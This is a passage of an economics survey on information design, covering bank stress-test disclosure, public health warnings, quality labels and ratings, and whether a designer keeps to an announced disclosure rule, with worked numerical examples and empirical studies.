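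None of these experiments compares withholding feedback early with withholding it late, one late review with frequent ones, or a cyclical contest with a winner-takes-all one. They also don't measure whether employees' advice becomes less reliable after a favourable assessment. A firm could test this by randomising which employees learn their assessment, then comparing each group's project forecasts with the outcomes.

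The evidence for the silent phase is mostly descriptive. Ely and colleagues cite David Maister, who observed in 1993 that partners in professional firms often withhold performance information from associates to prolong their trial period. Maister advised against the practice because it can discourage strong performers. Ely and colleagues suggest looking at promotion records. Their model predicts a cluster of promotions at the end of the silent phase and larger rewards for people promoted early. Some large firms reward early promotion more generously, but other theories predict that too. The cluster would be stronger evidence, particularly if it came when partners began to tell associates how they were doing.

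## Bank stress tests and the harm disclosure can do

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. Capital is the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other lenders. Central banks began testing large banks regularly after the 2008 financial crisis, and they usually publish the results. The regulator is the designer, and investors are the receivers. Unlike the employers in the previous section, who withheld news to get more work out of people, a bank regulator may have reason to withhold results even if it cares only about total welfare.

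### Insurance that disclosure destroys

Suppose that one of a hundred households will lose a $300,000 house to fire this year, and nobody knows which. Each can insure its house for $3,000. If a forecaster announces which house will burn, no insurer will cover it, and the other households no longer need insurance. If the forecast cannot prevent the fire, it only replaces a certain $3,000 payment with a 1% risk of losing $300,000. Revealing who will suffer a loss destroys the chance to insure against it. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

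Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, apply this to banks. In a simple version of their model, each bank needs 1 to pay its debts. A strong bank's asset is worth 1.4 on average and a weak bank's is worth 0.8, but an unforeseeable shock adds or subtracts 0.5. A strong bank ends up with 1.9 or 0.9 and a weak one with 1.3 or 0.3, so each falls short half the time. A bank can avoid this risk by selling its asset to investors for its expected value, as long as the price is at least 1. At a lower price, it would rather keep the asset and take the risk. Banks could also share the risk among themselves if their assets were worth at least 1 on average.

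If half the banks are strong and the regulator says nothing, investors expect any bank's asset to be worth 1.1. Every bank sells at that price, and none falls short. If the regulator publishes exact results, the strong banks, which would have been safe anyway, sell for 1.4. Investors offer the weak banks only 0.8, so those banks keep their assets, and half of them fall short.

If only a quarter of the banks are strong, the average asset is worth 0.95, so the regulator protects no banks by staying silent and needs to reveal something. Each strong bank's asset is worth 0.4 more than the required 1 and each weak bank's is worth 0.2 less, so one strong bank can offset two weak ones. The regulator can therefore pass all the strong banks and two thirds of the weak ones. Assets in the passing group are worth exactly 1 on average, and 75% of banks are protected.

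| Share of strong banks | Protected under silence | Protected under exact results | Protected under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| A quarter | 0% | 25% | 75% |

Like the school's rule in the hiring example, the best rule for the second case has to choose at random which of the identical weak banks pass. Without this lottery, the regulator could pass only the strong quarter of banks. The strong banks pay to protect the weak ones, because they sell for 1 an asset that would fetch 1.4 if the regulator disclosed exact results.

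### Which weak banks should pass

Goldstein and Leitner first assume, as in this example, that banks do not know their own condition. They prove that disclosing nothing is then optimal if and only if banks are worth at least 1 on average. If the average is lower, the regulator should pass every bank worth at least 1 and as many of the others as it can while keeping the average value of the passing banks at 1 or more. Full disclosure is optimal only if every bank is worth at least 1, and in that case every other rule does equally well.

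If the weak banks differ, the regulator has to choose which ones to pass. Passing a bank worth 0.9 uses up 0.1 of what the strong banks have to spare, and passing one worth 0.7 uses up 0.3, so the regulator can pass three of the first kind or one of the second. Under the shock above, each of these banks would fall short half the time, so passing the three prevents 1.5 shortfalls on average, compared with 0.5 for the one. The regulator should start with the best of the weak banks and work down, which gives a cutoff rule.

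A different kind of shock reverses this choice. Suppose that assets bring in 0.1 more than expected five times in six, and 0.5 less one time in six. A bank worth 0.9 now falls short only one time in six, so passing three such banks prevents half a shortfall on average. A bank worth 0.7 always falls short, so passing it prevents one full shortfall. The best rule now passes the weakest banks together with the strong ones and fails those in between.

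In general, the regulator divides each weak bank's chance of falling short by its distance below 1, and passes the banks with the highest ratios. A cutoff rule is optimal if this ratio rises with the bank's worth, as it does when shocks follow a normal or uniform distribution. The rule is also optimal if stronger banks have sufficiently better investment opportunities to lose.

### Banks that know their own condition

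A bank that knows it is strong may refuse to sell at the average price. Suppose a bank gains an extra 0.2 from having at least 1, because it can then keep a profitable line of business. A strong bank that doesn't sell would lose this 0.2 half the time. Selling therefore saves it an expected loss of 0.1, and it will sell for 1.3 but no less.

If half the banks are strong, silence no longer protects anyone. Investors would pay 1.1 for the average asset, but the strong banks refuse to sell at that price, and the weak banks' assets are worth too little for a sale to protect them. This is the same adverse selection that shrank the loan market without credit scores. To get the strong banks to sell, the regulator has to make the passing group worth 1.3 on average. Each strong bank's asset is worth 0.1 more than that and each weak bank's is worth 0.5 less, so the group can include one weak bank for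 every five strong ones. The best rule therefore protects 60% of banks. If having 1 were worth an extra 0.6 or more, the strong banks would accept 1.1 and silence would work again. In general, silence is optimal only if the average bank is worth at least the lowest price that the strongest bank will accept.

When strong banks differ, the regulator may need several passing grades. Suppose some are worth 1.4 and are willing to sell for 1.3, while others are worth 1.2 and are willing to sell for 1.1. A single group would require paying every bank 1.3, so the regulator does better with two groups. It then has to decide which weak banks to put in each.

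Goldstein and Leitner show that the regulator should group the weakest of the banks it passes with the strongest. Suppose instead that it has put seven banks worth 0.9 in the 1.3 group and four worth 0.6 in the 1.1 group. The seven use up 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 of what the strong banks in their group have to spare. The four would use up the same amount there, since 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, so the regulator can swap the two sets. In the 1.1 group, the four used up 4 × 0.5 = 2, but the seven use up only 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. The swap saves 0.6, which is enough to pass three more banks worth 0.9 in that group.

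Under the improved rule, a bank worth 0.6 sells for 1.3 and a bank worth 0.9 sells for 1.1, so the better bank would gain by throwing away assets before the test. Goldstein and Leitner therefore also look for the best rule that uses no lottery and is monotone, meaning that it never rewards a bank for being weaker. This rule generally has two cutoffs. Banks below the lower cutoff get no protection, those in the middle all sell at one price, and those above the upper cutoff sell for more. In some cases, full disclosure is the only optimal rule that meets these conditions.

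Pooling would also unravel if strong banks could prove their condition, because they would do so without considering the harm to weak banks. Goldstein and Leitner point out that a regulator may therefore need to restrict what banks reveal about themselves. Likewise, a government that rescues weak banks may do better to also give money to some strong ones, so that investors cannot tell them apart. During the 2008 crisis, the US Federal Reserve published its stress-test results but did not name the banks that used its special lending facilities.

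### Publishing the test itself

A regulator must also decide whether to tell banks how the test works. In this case the bank is the receiver, because it learns about the regulator from the test's formulas before choosing its loans and investments. Investors are the receivers of test results, from which they learn about banks that have already made those choices.

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, study this second decision. In their model, a bank knows how well a risky investment would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect forecast. The bank wants to take more risk than is good for society. If the bank makes the investment and the forecast is too low, the bank fails the test, must switch to a safe asset and suffers a penalty.

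Suppose 300 banks each have one possible investment, and 100 of these investments are bad, 100 fair and 100 good. To society, a bad investment is worth −1, a fair one 0.8 and a good one 1. A bank gains 1 if its investment passes and loses 2 if it fails, so when the bank does not know the forecast, it invests only if the investment has at least a two-thirds chance of passing. The standard test would pass 40% of bad investments, 60% of fair ones and 85% of good ones. An easier test would pass 60%, 80% and 95%.

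If the regulator reveals its forecasts, banks make every investment that would pass, including 40 they know are bad. Regulators call this gaming the test. If the regulator keeps its forecasts secret, banks with bad investments hold back for fear of failing, but so do banks with fair ones. Losing the fair investments makes secrecy slightly worse than disclosure. Under the easier test, banks with fair investments are confident enough to go ahead, while those with bad ones still hold back.

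| Test | Value to society if forecasts are revealed | Value to society if forecasts are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93 | 85 |
| Easier | 99 | 159 |

Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full openness if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. But partial disclosure can be better than either when banks are very eager to take risks. To deter them by secrecy alone, the regulator would need a test so hard that many good investments failed it. It can instead set an easier test and tell each bank only whether its forecast is above or below a cutoff. A bank with a low forecast then expects to fail and becomes more cautious, though a bank with a high forecast takes too much risk.

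A rule with one cutoff does as well as a rule with more cutoffs. For some parameter values, a non-monotone rule does better by giving very low forecasts the same message as very high ones. Full disclosure can also beat secrecy if banks differ widely and must all face the same pass mark, because a test easy enough to reassure cautious banks won't deter bold ones. A regulator that cannot commit to partial disclosure may have to choose between revealing everything and revealing nothing, a problem covered in a later section.

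### What the Federal Reserve publishes

The Federal Reserve's stress test uses data from each bank and 21 component models to project the bank's capital over nine quarters in a hypothetical recession. The law requires the Federal Reserve to publish a summary of the results, and what it publishes is far more detailed than a pass or a fail. Its proposed rule *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that it releases every tested bank's projected losses, revenues and capital ratios each June.

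Since 2020, the results have also helped set each bank's capital requirement. If a bank's main capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the hypothetical recession, and its planned dividends for four quarters equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, it must hold an extra buffer of 4%. Goldstein and Leitner's basic model takes the strength of banks as given, but a regulator that can make weak banks hold more capital has less need to hide which banks are weak. Tested banks' capital ratios have more than doubled since 2009. If all tested banks are now above the level at which they would run into trouble, publishing their results does no harm in the model.

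The Federal Reserve was slower to publish the test itself. In 2019, it began to release more about the structure of its models and a list of the main variables in each, but not enough for a bank to reproduce its result. Banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still fail. In December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the test, and industry groups sued it the same month. Hintze (2026) reports that the lawsuit objected to the opaque models and their volatile results.

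In October 2025, the Federal Reserve released the equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations of its stress test models. It proposed to publish this documentation every year and invite comments on the recession scenarios and any material changes to the models. Its stated reasons were fairness, better models and fewer surprises for banks planning their capital.

The proposal also gave arguments against disclosure. Banks could move into risks that the models underestimate, and the same weakness could then build up at many banks. The Federal Reserve calls reliance on one shared model "model monoculture". Banks might also put less effort into measuring risk themselves. And if the regulator has to consult the public before each material change, its models may become outdated. As an example of an outdated model losing its value, the proposal cited a study of stress tests at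 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies. It nonetheless concluded that the benefits of disclosure justified the drawbacks.

One part of the proposal would limit gaming by basing the test on banks' balance sheets at the end of September instead of December. The regulator could then publish the scenarios for comment after that date, too late for banks to adjust their holdings to them. But the models would remain public from year to year, so the earlier date would do little to stop banks from exploiting a known weakness in them. It would also make the data a quarter older. In a joint letter with other financial trade groups, SIFMA (2026) asked the Federal Reserve to keep the December date, arguing that the change would make projections more volatile and create operational problems.

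The Federal Reserve ran the 2026 test mostly with the previous year's models while it considered the comments. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) also voted to leave capital buffers unchanged until 2027. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell less in the June results than in any other test since the 2020 reform. One year's result cannot show whether banks used the published equations, because it also depends on the scenario and the banks' profitability.

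The Federal Reserve's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They took effect on November 2. At the same time, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its models for the 2027 test and proposed further changes to them. The rules closely follow the proposals, according to 鲍's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. From 2028, the buffer for a bank tested in consecutive years will be based on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Michael Barr, who cast the opposing vote, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

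Averaging two results reduces a bank's fear of an unlucky year without revealing the models. In Leitner and Williams's model, an easier secret test can also reduce this fear. The Federal Reserve has chosen both to average results and to publish its models, so it gives up the deterrent effect of keeping them secret. Whether that matters depends on how far banks can find risks that the models miss, and the scenarios will still vary from year to year.

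### How markets and banks respond

Investors learn from published results, as the model assumes. The Federal Reserve's proposal cites nine studies to support its statement that results tend to move banks' share prices and the cost of insuring against their default. But these movements do not show that publication does good. In the example where half the banks are strong, publishing exact results would raise the price of a strong bank's asset from 1.1 to 1.4 and lower the price of a weak bank's to 0.8, and the weak banks would lose their protection.

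Goldstein and Leitner add that it is hard to separate the effect of publication from the effects of measures that often accompany it. When the Federal Reserve published its 2009 stress test results, the government also guaranteed capital to banks that could not raise it privately. Goldstein and Leitner suggest that the main purpose of disclosure was probably to convince investors that this guarantee was credible.

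Market discipline is the main argument for publication missing from the insurance model. A bank that expects investors to see its result may take fewer risks or raise more capital beforehand, whereas a weak bank that expects to share a grade with strong ones has less reason to. Some research finds that banks take less risk when regulators publish results. But a 2023 study by Kok and co-authors attributes the drop in risk at European banks more to close supervision during the test than to publication. If that is right, a regulator could get much of the benefit by testing banks rigorously and publishing less.

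The evidence on secret models is less direct. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler and co-authors, which suggests that uncertainty about new American mortgage rules led banks to lend less. This fits Leitner and Williams's prediction that banks avoid useful investments when they do not know how the regulator will judge them, but the banks in the study were uncertain about rules the government had not yet settled, not about a test it kept secret.

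## Public warnings and labels about health and product risks

An agency that warns about storms, epidemics or contaminated food usually wants people to change what they do, and may want them to be more cautious than they would choose to be. By contrast, a regulator that hides which banks are weak wants investors to keep dealing with all of them.

### False alarms

Suppose a threat is severe in 20% of periods and mild in the rest. People take precautions if they think the chance of a severe threat is at least one half, so without warnings they never do. If the agency warns only when the threat is severe, people take precautions in 20% of periods.

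An agency that wants as much precaution as possible warns in every severe period and in a quarter of the mild ones. Severe periods make up 20% of the total and mild periods 80%, so the agency warns in 40% of periods, twice as often as if it warned only in severe ones. Half of its warnings are false alarms. People who hear a warning therefore think there is an even chance of a severe threat, which is just enough to make them act.

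People gain nothing from warnings with the extra false alarms, just as the recruiter gains nothing by hiring from a generous pool of A students. Suppose precautions cost 1 and prevent a loss of 2 if the threat is severe. Over ten periods, people lose 4 without warnings. With exact warnings, they lose only the 2 they spend on precautions. With the extra false alarms, they spend 4 on precautions, which is as much as they would lose without warnings.

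Under the agency's best rule, the share of warnings that are false alarms depends on how sure people need to be before they act, not on how rare the threat is. If precautions are so easy that people act on a 10% chance, nine warnings in ten can be false. A high share of false alarms is therefore not, by itself, evidence of poor forecasting. An agency with detailed forecasts also does not need to choose at random which mild periods get a warning, because it can warn whenever the forecast risk passes a cutoff lower than the one people would choose.

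### When a false alarm weakens the next warning

Suppose people in the example are only 90% sure that the agency's information is reliable, instead of certain. If it is unreliable, the agency warns just as often but at random, so only a fifth of its warnings precede a severe threat. Under the original rule, people would then put the chance of a severe threat after a warning at 47%, and they would ignore the warning. The agency has to cut its false alarms from 25% to about 22% of mild periods to get people to act.

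Each warning now also affects the next one. People's confidence in the agency rises to 96% after a correct warning. It falls to 84% after a false alarm, and the agency can then give false alarms in only about 20% of mild periods.

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, study the trade-off between how people respond to a warning today and how they respond to later ones, with World Health Organization alerts in mind. They find that an agency with a poor reputation downplays threats, while one with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates them. Only an agency with a middling reputation discloses everything it knows. Some missed alerts and false alarms may therefore be deliberate, even if the agency wants people to respond well over the long run.

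Officials also have their own reputations to protect. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in *Crying wolf* that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happens. This tends to produce too few warnings, so an agency's announced rule may have to counteract its staff's reluctance to warn.

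### Downplaying and exaggerating an epidemic

During an epidemic, a government may want some people to stay at home and others to keep working. *Informing the Public about a Pandemic* (de Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang, 2021) studies a government that commits to a rule for reporting how severe an epidemic is. People then weigh the economic cost of staying at home against the health risk of going out, which is smaller if others stay at home.

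Their formulas give simple results in the following case. The cost of staying at home is spread evenly across people from 0 to 100. If everyone goes out, each person can expect a health loss of 20 in a mild epidemic and 100 in a severe one. These losses are proportional to the share of people who go out. A sixth of people stay at home if they know that the epidemic is mild, and half do if they know that it is severe.

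If the two kinds of epidemic are equally likely and the government cares only about the economic cost, it should report every mild epidemic and a fifth of the severe ones as mild. After a report of "mild", a quarter of people stay at home. In the severe epidemics that the government hides, people with costs between 25 and 50 go to work instead of staying in. In the mild ones, the extra people who stay at home lose little by doing so. Compared with telling the truth, this policy lowers the average economic cost by only 1% but raises health losses by 9%.

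A government that cares only about health has no reason to distort its reports in this example, but it would have one if the disease were more dangerous. Suppose the health losses are 100 in a mild epidemic and 500 in a severe one, and a quarter of epidemics are severe. The government should then report a third of the mild epidemics as severe. Compared with truthful reporting, this lowers the share of people who stay at home in a severe epidemic from 83% to 75%, but raises it from 50% to 75% in the mild epidemics reported as severe. Overall, health losses fall by 1.6% and the economic cost rises by 12.5%.

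De Véricourt and colleagues find that the government should always tell the truth if the economy gets between one half and four fifths of the total weight in its decisions. This includes a government that simply adds up economic and health costs, even though people in the model ignore the risk they pose to others. Outside that range, the answer depends on how dangerous the disease is:

| Danger of the disease | More than 4/5 of the weight on the economy | Less than 1/2 of the weight on the economy |
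|---|---|---|
| Low | Say nothing | Tell the truth |
| Intermediate | Downplay if people are very worried, otherwise say nothing | Exaggerate if people are not worried enough, otherwise say nothing |
| High | Tell the truth | Say nothing |

("Low" and "high" mark different levels in the two columns.)

Greater economic inequality makes a government downplay the severity of an epidemic more and exaggerate it less. In the first example, if the cost of staying at home ranged only from 10 to 90, the government would hide about 4% of severe epidemics instead of 20%. De Véricourt and colleagues prove this for costs that vary evenly across people and find the same pattern in simulations with other distributions.

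In these examples, a government with lopsided priorities gains a little by distorting its reports. The model therefore explains why such a government might do so, but gives little reason for one with balanced priorities to do the same.

#### People who protect or endanger their contacts

De Véricourt and colleagues assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. *A Scalable Bayesian Persuasion Framework for Epidemic Containment on Heterogeneous Networks* (Pathak and Kulkarni, 2022) instead places people in a network, where one person's precautions also protect their contacts. Suppose four friends form a ring, so that each meets two of the others. If two friends on opposite sides are careful, the other two meet only careful people and can take fewer precautions themselves.

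Total effort in this case is the number of careful people, which depends on the network, times the effort each one makes, which depends on beliefs about the epidemic. The government can therefore choose its disclosure rule as if each person lived alone, without knowing who meets whom. Full disclosure produces the most effort if each person's effort rises faster and faster as they become more worried, and disclosing nothing does if it levels off. This result depends on a friend's precautions protecting a person as well as their own.

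Governments can also fine people who break the rules. In Xu, Chen and colleagues' *Strategic Communications with Socializing Agents under Unknown Public Health Threats* (2025), some people get extra enjoyment from going out, which raises the risk for everyone else and makes others more willing to stay at home. The government commits in advance to its messages and its fines. It uses messages alone when the epidemic is mild, and also when severity is in a moderate-to-high range where most people will comply voluntarily. At other levels it uses fines, and people can tell how severe the epidemic is from the size of the fine. The fine can be smaller when the epidemic is worse, because people who know how bad it is need less pressure to stay at home.

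### A pass mark changes what firms make

Hygiene grades and food warning labels usually use a cutoff, but firms can change what is being measured. In the earlier grading examples, a cutoff grouped students of different ability. A firm that can choose its quality exactly has no reason to exceed a pass mark, so firms that pass may all end up at the mark itself, in which case buyers can infer their exact quality from a pass.

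*Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) shows that simple schemes of this kind are optimal under standard assumptions. A regulator chooses a rating rule to benefit consumers, and a producer then chooses its product's price and quality. The best rule is often pass/fail or "quality assurance", which sets a minimum standard and reports the exact quality of products above it. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) studies a simpler version in which a product's price equals the quality buyers expect.

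Suppose that making a product of quality *q* costs a weak firm *q*²/2 and a strong firm *q*²/4. Under exact labels, a weak firm chooses a quality of 1 and a strong firm chooses 2, because any further quality would cost more than it adds to the price. With a pass mark of 2, a weak firm that falls short can sell only at a price of zero, so it is just willing to make a product of quality 2, which costs 2 and sells for 2. With a pass mark of 4, weak firms give up, but strong firms are just willing to meet it.

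| Share of strong firms | Average quality with exact labels | With a pass mark of 2 | With a pass mark of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Two thirds | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

The regulator should therefore set a demanding standard where strong firms are common and one that every firm can meet where they are rare. If a few firms were efficient enough to choose a quality of 3 under exact labels, a regulator with a pass mark of 2 should also report exact quality above that mark, because those firms would cut their quality to 2 if the label showed only a pass.

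Zapechelnyuk considered only rating rules that don't involve randomness. Xiao finds that randomizing doesn't help for many common distributions of ability, but does if firms of middling ability are rare enough. In that case, the regulator could give a seal to every product that meets the standard and publish detailed assessments of a random selection of them. Curello and Sinander analyze Zapechelnyuk's model and find that ratings should become more informative when quality becomes more expensive to produce.

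Some of the effort firms put into earning a label does not improve the product. In *Labels*, Whitmeyer (2026) studies the case in which none of it does, and shows that labels revealing exact quality then distinguish too finely among the worst firms. Each label must be costly enough to deter weaker firms from claiming it, and every stronger firm must bear that cost too. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a firm's gain equals the quality buyers attribute to it, and effort costs all firms nearly the same. Exact labels then cost firms an average of 0.50. If the worst tenth share one free label, the average falls to 0.45, while the mean squared error of buyers' estimates rises by less than 0.0001.

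Evidence from eBay supports fitting the standard to the market. When the company made its seller badge harder to earn, buyers gained mostly in markets with many complaints, according to the American Economic Association's account of work by Xiang Hui and co-authors. Hui suggests that a ride-hailing platform might benefit from a lower standard, since passengers need only an adequate driver.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

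In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. In a 2003 study, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores then rose by about 5%. Before the grades were posted, restaurants' revenue had not responded to their hygiene scores, but afterwards an A raised revenue by about 5%. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California, after allowing for changes in other digestive illnesses. Simon, Leslie and colleagues later estimated the fall at 13.1%.

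The 20% figure became influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the figure in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. But when Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009, they found that the evidence did not support it.

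California's largest salmonella outbreak hit the south of the state before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began. They fell similarly in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same "effect" of grading there. The estimated effect also disappeared without the original method's assumption that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles.

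Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They agreed that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) asked in response whether one county's grades could have cut illness by a fifth throughout the region at once. Some spillover is plausible, for example through restaurant chains, but an equally large and immediate one is much less plausible.

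The health benefit is therefore unproven, though it may exist. A few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, and Ho and colleagues note that better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

Ho and colleagues did not dispute the changes in inspection scores and revenue, which suggest that both diners and restaurants responded to the grades. It is less clear how much the kitchens themselves improved, since inspectors can also help a restaurant over a cutoff. Earlier work by Ho found large differences between inspectors in New York.

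None of these studies tests a different cutoff, but a trial in San Francisco tested a label for the worst restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. An alert shown only on those restaurants' pages lowered intentions by a further 9%. It also made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert, so it affected hygiene as well as diners' choices.

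### Chile's food warning labels

Since June 2016, Chile has required a black octagon on packaged food that is high in sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat. The sugar limit for solid food started at 22.5 grams per 100 grams, and the government lowered it to 15 grams in 2018 and 10 grams in 2019.

Taillie and co-authors (2020) estimated that households bought 24% less of the labeled drinks than they would have if the trend before the law had continued. The law also restricted advertising to children and sales in schools, so the labels may not account for the whole fall. Firms also changed their recipes. Reyes and co-authors (2020) found that the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the law's first stage.

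Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) separate these responses in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*. Using supermarket records, they find that shoppers switched mainly away from products they had wrongly believed to be healthy. This fits the persuasion model, since shoppers learn nothing new from an octagon on a chocolate bar. On the supply side, many products ended up just below the limits, as the pass-mark example predicts.

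They estimate that the labels made consumers better off by the equivalent of 1.8% of their spending on the products studied. The gain came both from shoppers switching to other products and from firms changing their products in response to the labels.

The choice of limit matters because a firm will reformulate only if the limit is within reach. The maker of a cereal with 25 grams of sugar may cut it to 22 to avoid a label, but if the limit is 10, the maker may accept the label and keep the sugar. A very strict limit also puts labels on so many products that they no longer help shoppers compare one product with another. Barahona and co-authors find that labels with the best limits would benefit consumers about as much as a sugar tax and help poorer households relatively more.

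### Star ratings of health plans

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers offer plans under the US public health insurance programme for older people. The government gives each plan a rating of up to five stars. In *Quality Disclosure and Regulation* (2025), Vatter estimates how people choose plans and how insurers choose quality, then simulates other ways of awarding the stars.

Vatter finds that people know too little about the plans and that insurers provide too little quality. A simple redesign of the ratings would raise total welfare by the equivalent of 3.7 monthly premiums. More than half of this gain would come from better plans, and the rest from better-informed choices.

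A well-designed rating can do better than telling people everything. Insurers with few competitors tend to provide too little quality even when customers can see it, and a coarse rating can make them meet a higher standard. A single well-placed pass mark would achieve 98% of the welfare available from ratings. These figures come from simulations, not an actual reform, but they suggest that the position of the cutoffs matters far more than the number of stars.

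### Is deliberate over-warning deception?

The agency in the first example knows that the threat is mild but warns people anyway, to get them to do something they would not do if they knew the facts. One objection is that this manipulates people by using their beliefs as a tool to get a result, and burdens them with precautions that the agency knows they do not need for their own safety.

The usual reply is that a publicly known rule deceives no one. If the agency has announced that half of its warnings are false alarms, people can correctly take a warning to mean an even chance of a severe threat. Those who act on it are making the best choice for themselves given what they know.

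This reply assumes that people know the rule and interpret warnings correctly, and that the agency loses their trust if it breaks the rule. The wording of the warning also matters, because "a severe storm is coming" is false in a mild period whatever rule the agency has published, while "we advise you to take precautions" is not.

Even with honest wording, the agency withholds information people would want. In the example, exact warnings would save them 2 over ten periods. An agency that simply thinks people are too careless makes them worse off by their own standards, even though it told them in advance that it would.

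The case for over-warning is much stronger if precautions also protect others. Suppose each person's precautions are worth 1.5 to the rest of the community in every period, mild or severe. With exact warnings, people take precautions in two periods out of ten, so each person gives up 2 and gains 3 from the others' care. With the extra false alarms, each gives up 4 and gains 6. Everyone is better off by 1, and could reasonably vote for the rule in advance.

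That defence needs evidence about the particular risk. In de Véricourt and colleagues' model, people's caution also protects others, yet a government that weighs economic and health losses equally does best by telling the truth. False alarms may also burden people unevenly, because someone who can work from home loses much less than someone who misses a day's wages.

Withholding information is sometimes easier to defend than exaggerating a risk. *Trust matters more than transparency* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020), an essay from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, gives leaks about coming quarantines in Italy and Spain as an example of harmful openness, because they set off mass flight from the cities. Keeping a quarantine's timing secret hides the government's plans for a few days, while exaggerating a threat leaves people unsure how dangerous it is, which they need to know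 to make their own decisions.

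## Whether the designer keeps to the announced rule

An agency that says half of its warnings will be false alarms still has to keep to that share once it knows how dangerous each threat is. Every rule in the earlier sections depends on this kind of commitment. The designer always follows the announced rule, even if it would prefer to send a different message after learning the state.

### The temptation to upgrade

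In the basic hiring example, a school with 1,000 students gives As to all 300 skilled students and to 300 of the 700 unskilled ones. Once the school knows that a student is unskilled, it would rather give an A every time, because only students with As get placed.

But recruiters stop hiring if they expect even one upgrade, because fewer than half of the A students (300 of 601) would then be skilled. If they expect the school to upgrade everyone, they learn nothing from an A. So the school loses all 600 placements because it is free to change grades.

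### What could hold a school to its rule

A published formula helps if outsiders can check its inputs. A bank that has the Federal Reserve's equations can compare its own calculation with the official result. When a school sets and marks its own exam, a recruiter cannot check the marks, so the school can mark generously while still following its published grade boundaries.

A statute binds the designer only on the points it covers. Under the seven-year limit on US credit records, a lender who finds an older missed payment on a file can prove a breach. But the limit does not set how much weight a bureau must give everything else.

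Audits work best for simple rules. Suppose an auditor checks one transcript in twenty, and each unjustified A gains the school one placement. To deter them, the penalty for each unjustified A the auditor finds must be at least as bad as losing twenty placements. Such an audit does not work when the rule assigns grades by lottery, because a single transcript cannot prove a breach. Chen and colleagues add that a rule may also be too intricate to audit if it gives the same grade to separate ranges of ability.

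Reputation can replace formal enforcement if the school cares enough about placing future classes and recruiters eventually learn who was skilled. *Persuasion for the long run* studies a designer whose only source of credibility is the wish to keep a good public record. If receivers can see all the feedback on past accuracy, the designer often has to suffer punishments even while keeping to the rule. The hiring example suggests that this happens because the school will give some unskilled students Bs only if giving them As would hurt it later, but its rule also requires As for 300 unskilled students, and it suffers the same penalty for those. A record that shows only coarse summary statistics, such as that half of last year's A students proved to be skilled, avoids the problem because no single A counts against the school. With such records, reputation can support the full persuasion outcome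 without any loss to the designer.

### When outsiders see only the share of each grade

The share of students who get each grade is easier to check than the rule that decides who gets it. Many universities publish these shares, so a school that has announced 60% As cannot give everyone an A without being detected. It can still change which students get the As. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a rule credible if the designer cannot gain by reassigning messages (here, grades) while keeping the share of each message the same, given how receivers respond.

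Whether fixing the share of As keeps the school to its rule depends on which students it wants to place. If every placement is worth 1 to the school, it gains nothing by moving an A from a skilled student to an unskilled one. Lin and Liu show that all rules are credible when the designer's payoff does not depend on the state, so the school in the hiring example can place its full 60% by fixing the share of As. However, the school also loses nothing by moving an A, so a small favour from a parent could tempt it. The rule is safer if placing a skilled student is worth 2 and placing an unskilled one is worth 1, because each such move then lowers the school's payoff by 1.

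Suppose instead that the school wants to keep its best students for its own graduate programme. Placing any student is worth 2, keeping a skilled one is worth 1 and keeping an unskilled one is worth nothing. These are the payoffs of a used-car dealer in Lin and Liu's paper, who would rather be left with good cars than bad ones. In a class of 100, the original rule earns the school 120 from its 60 placements. But the school can take the As from all 30 skilled students and give them to 30 of the 40 unskilled students who had Bs. It still awards 60 As, but recruiters now hire only unskilled students, and the school earns 150 because it also keeps the 30 skilled ones.

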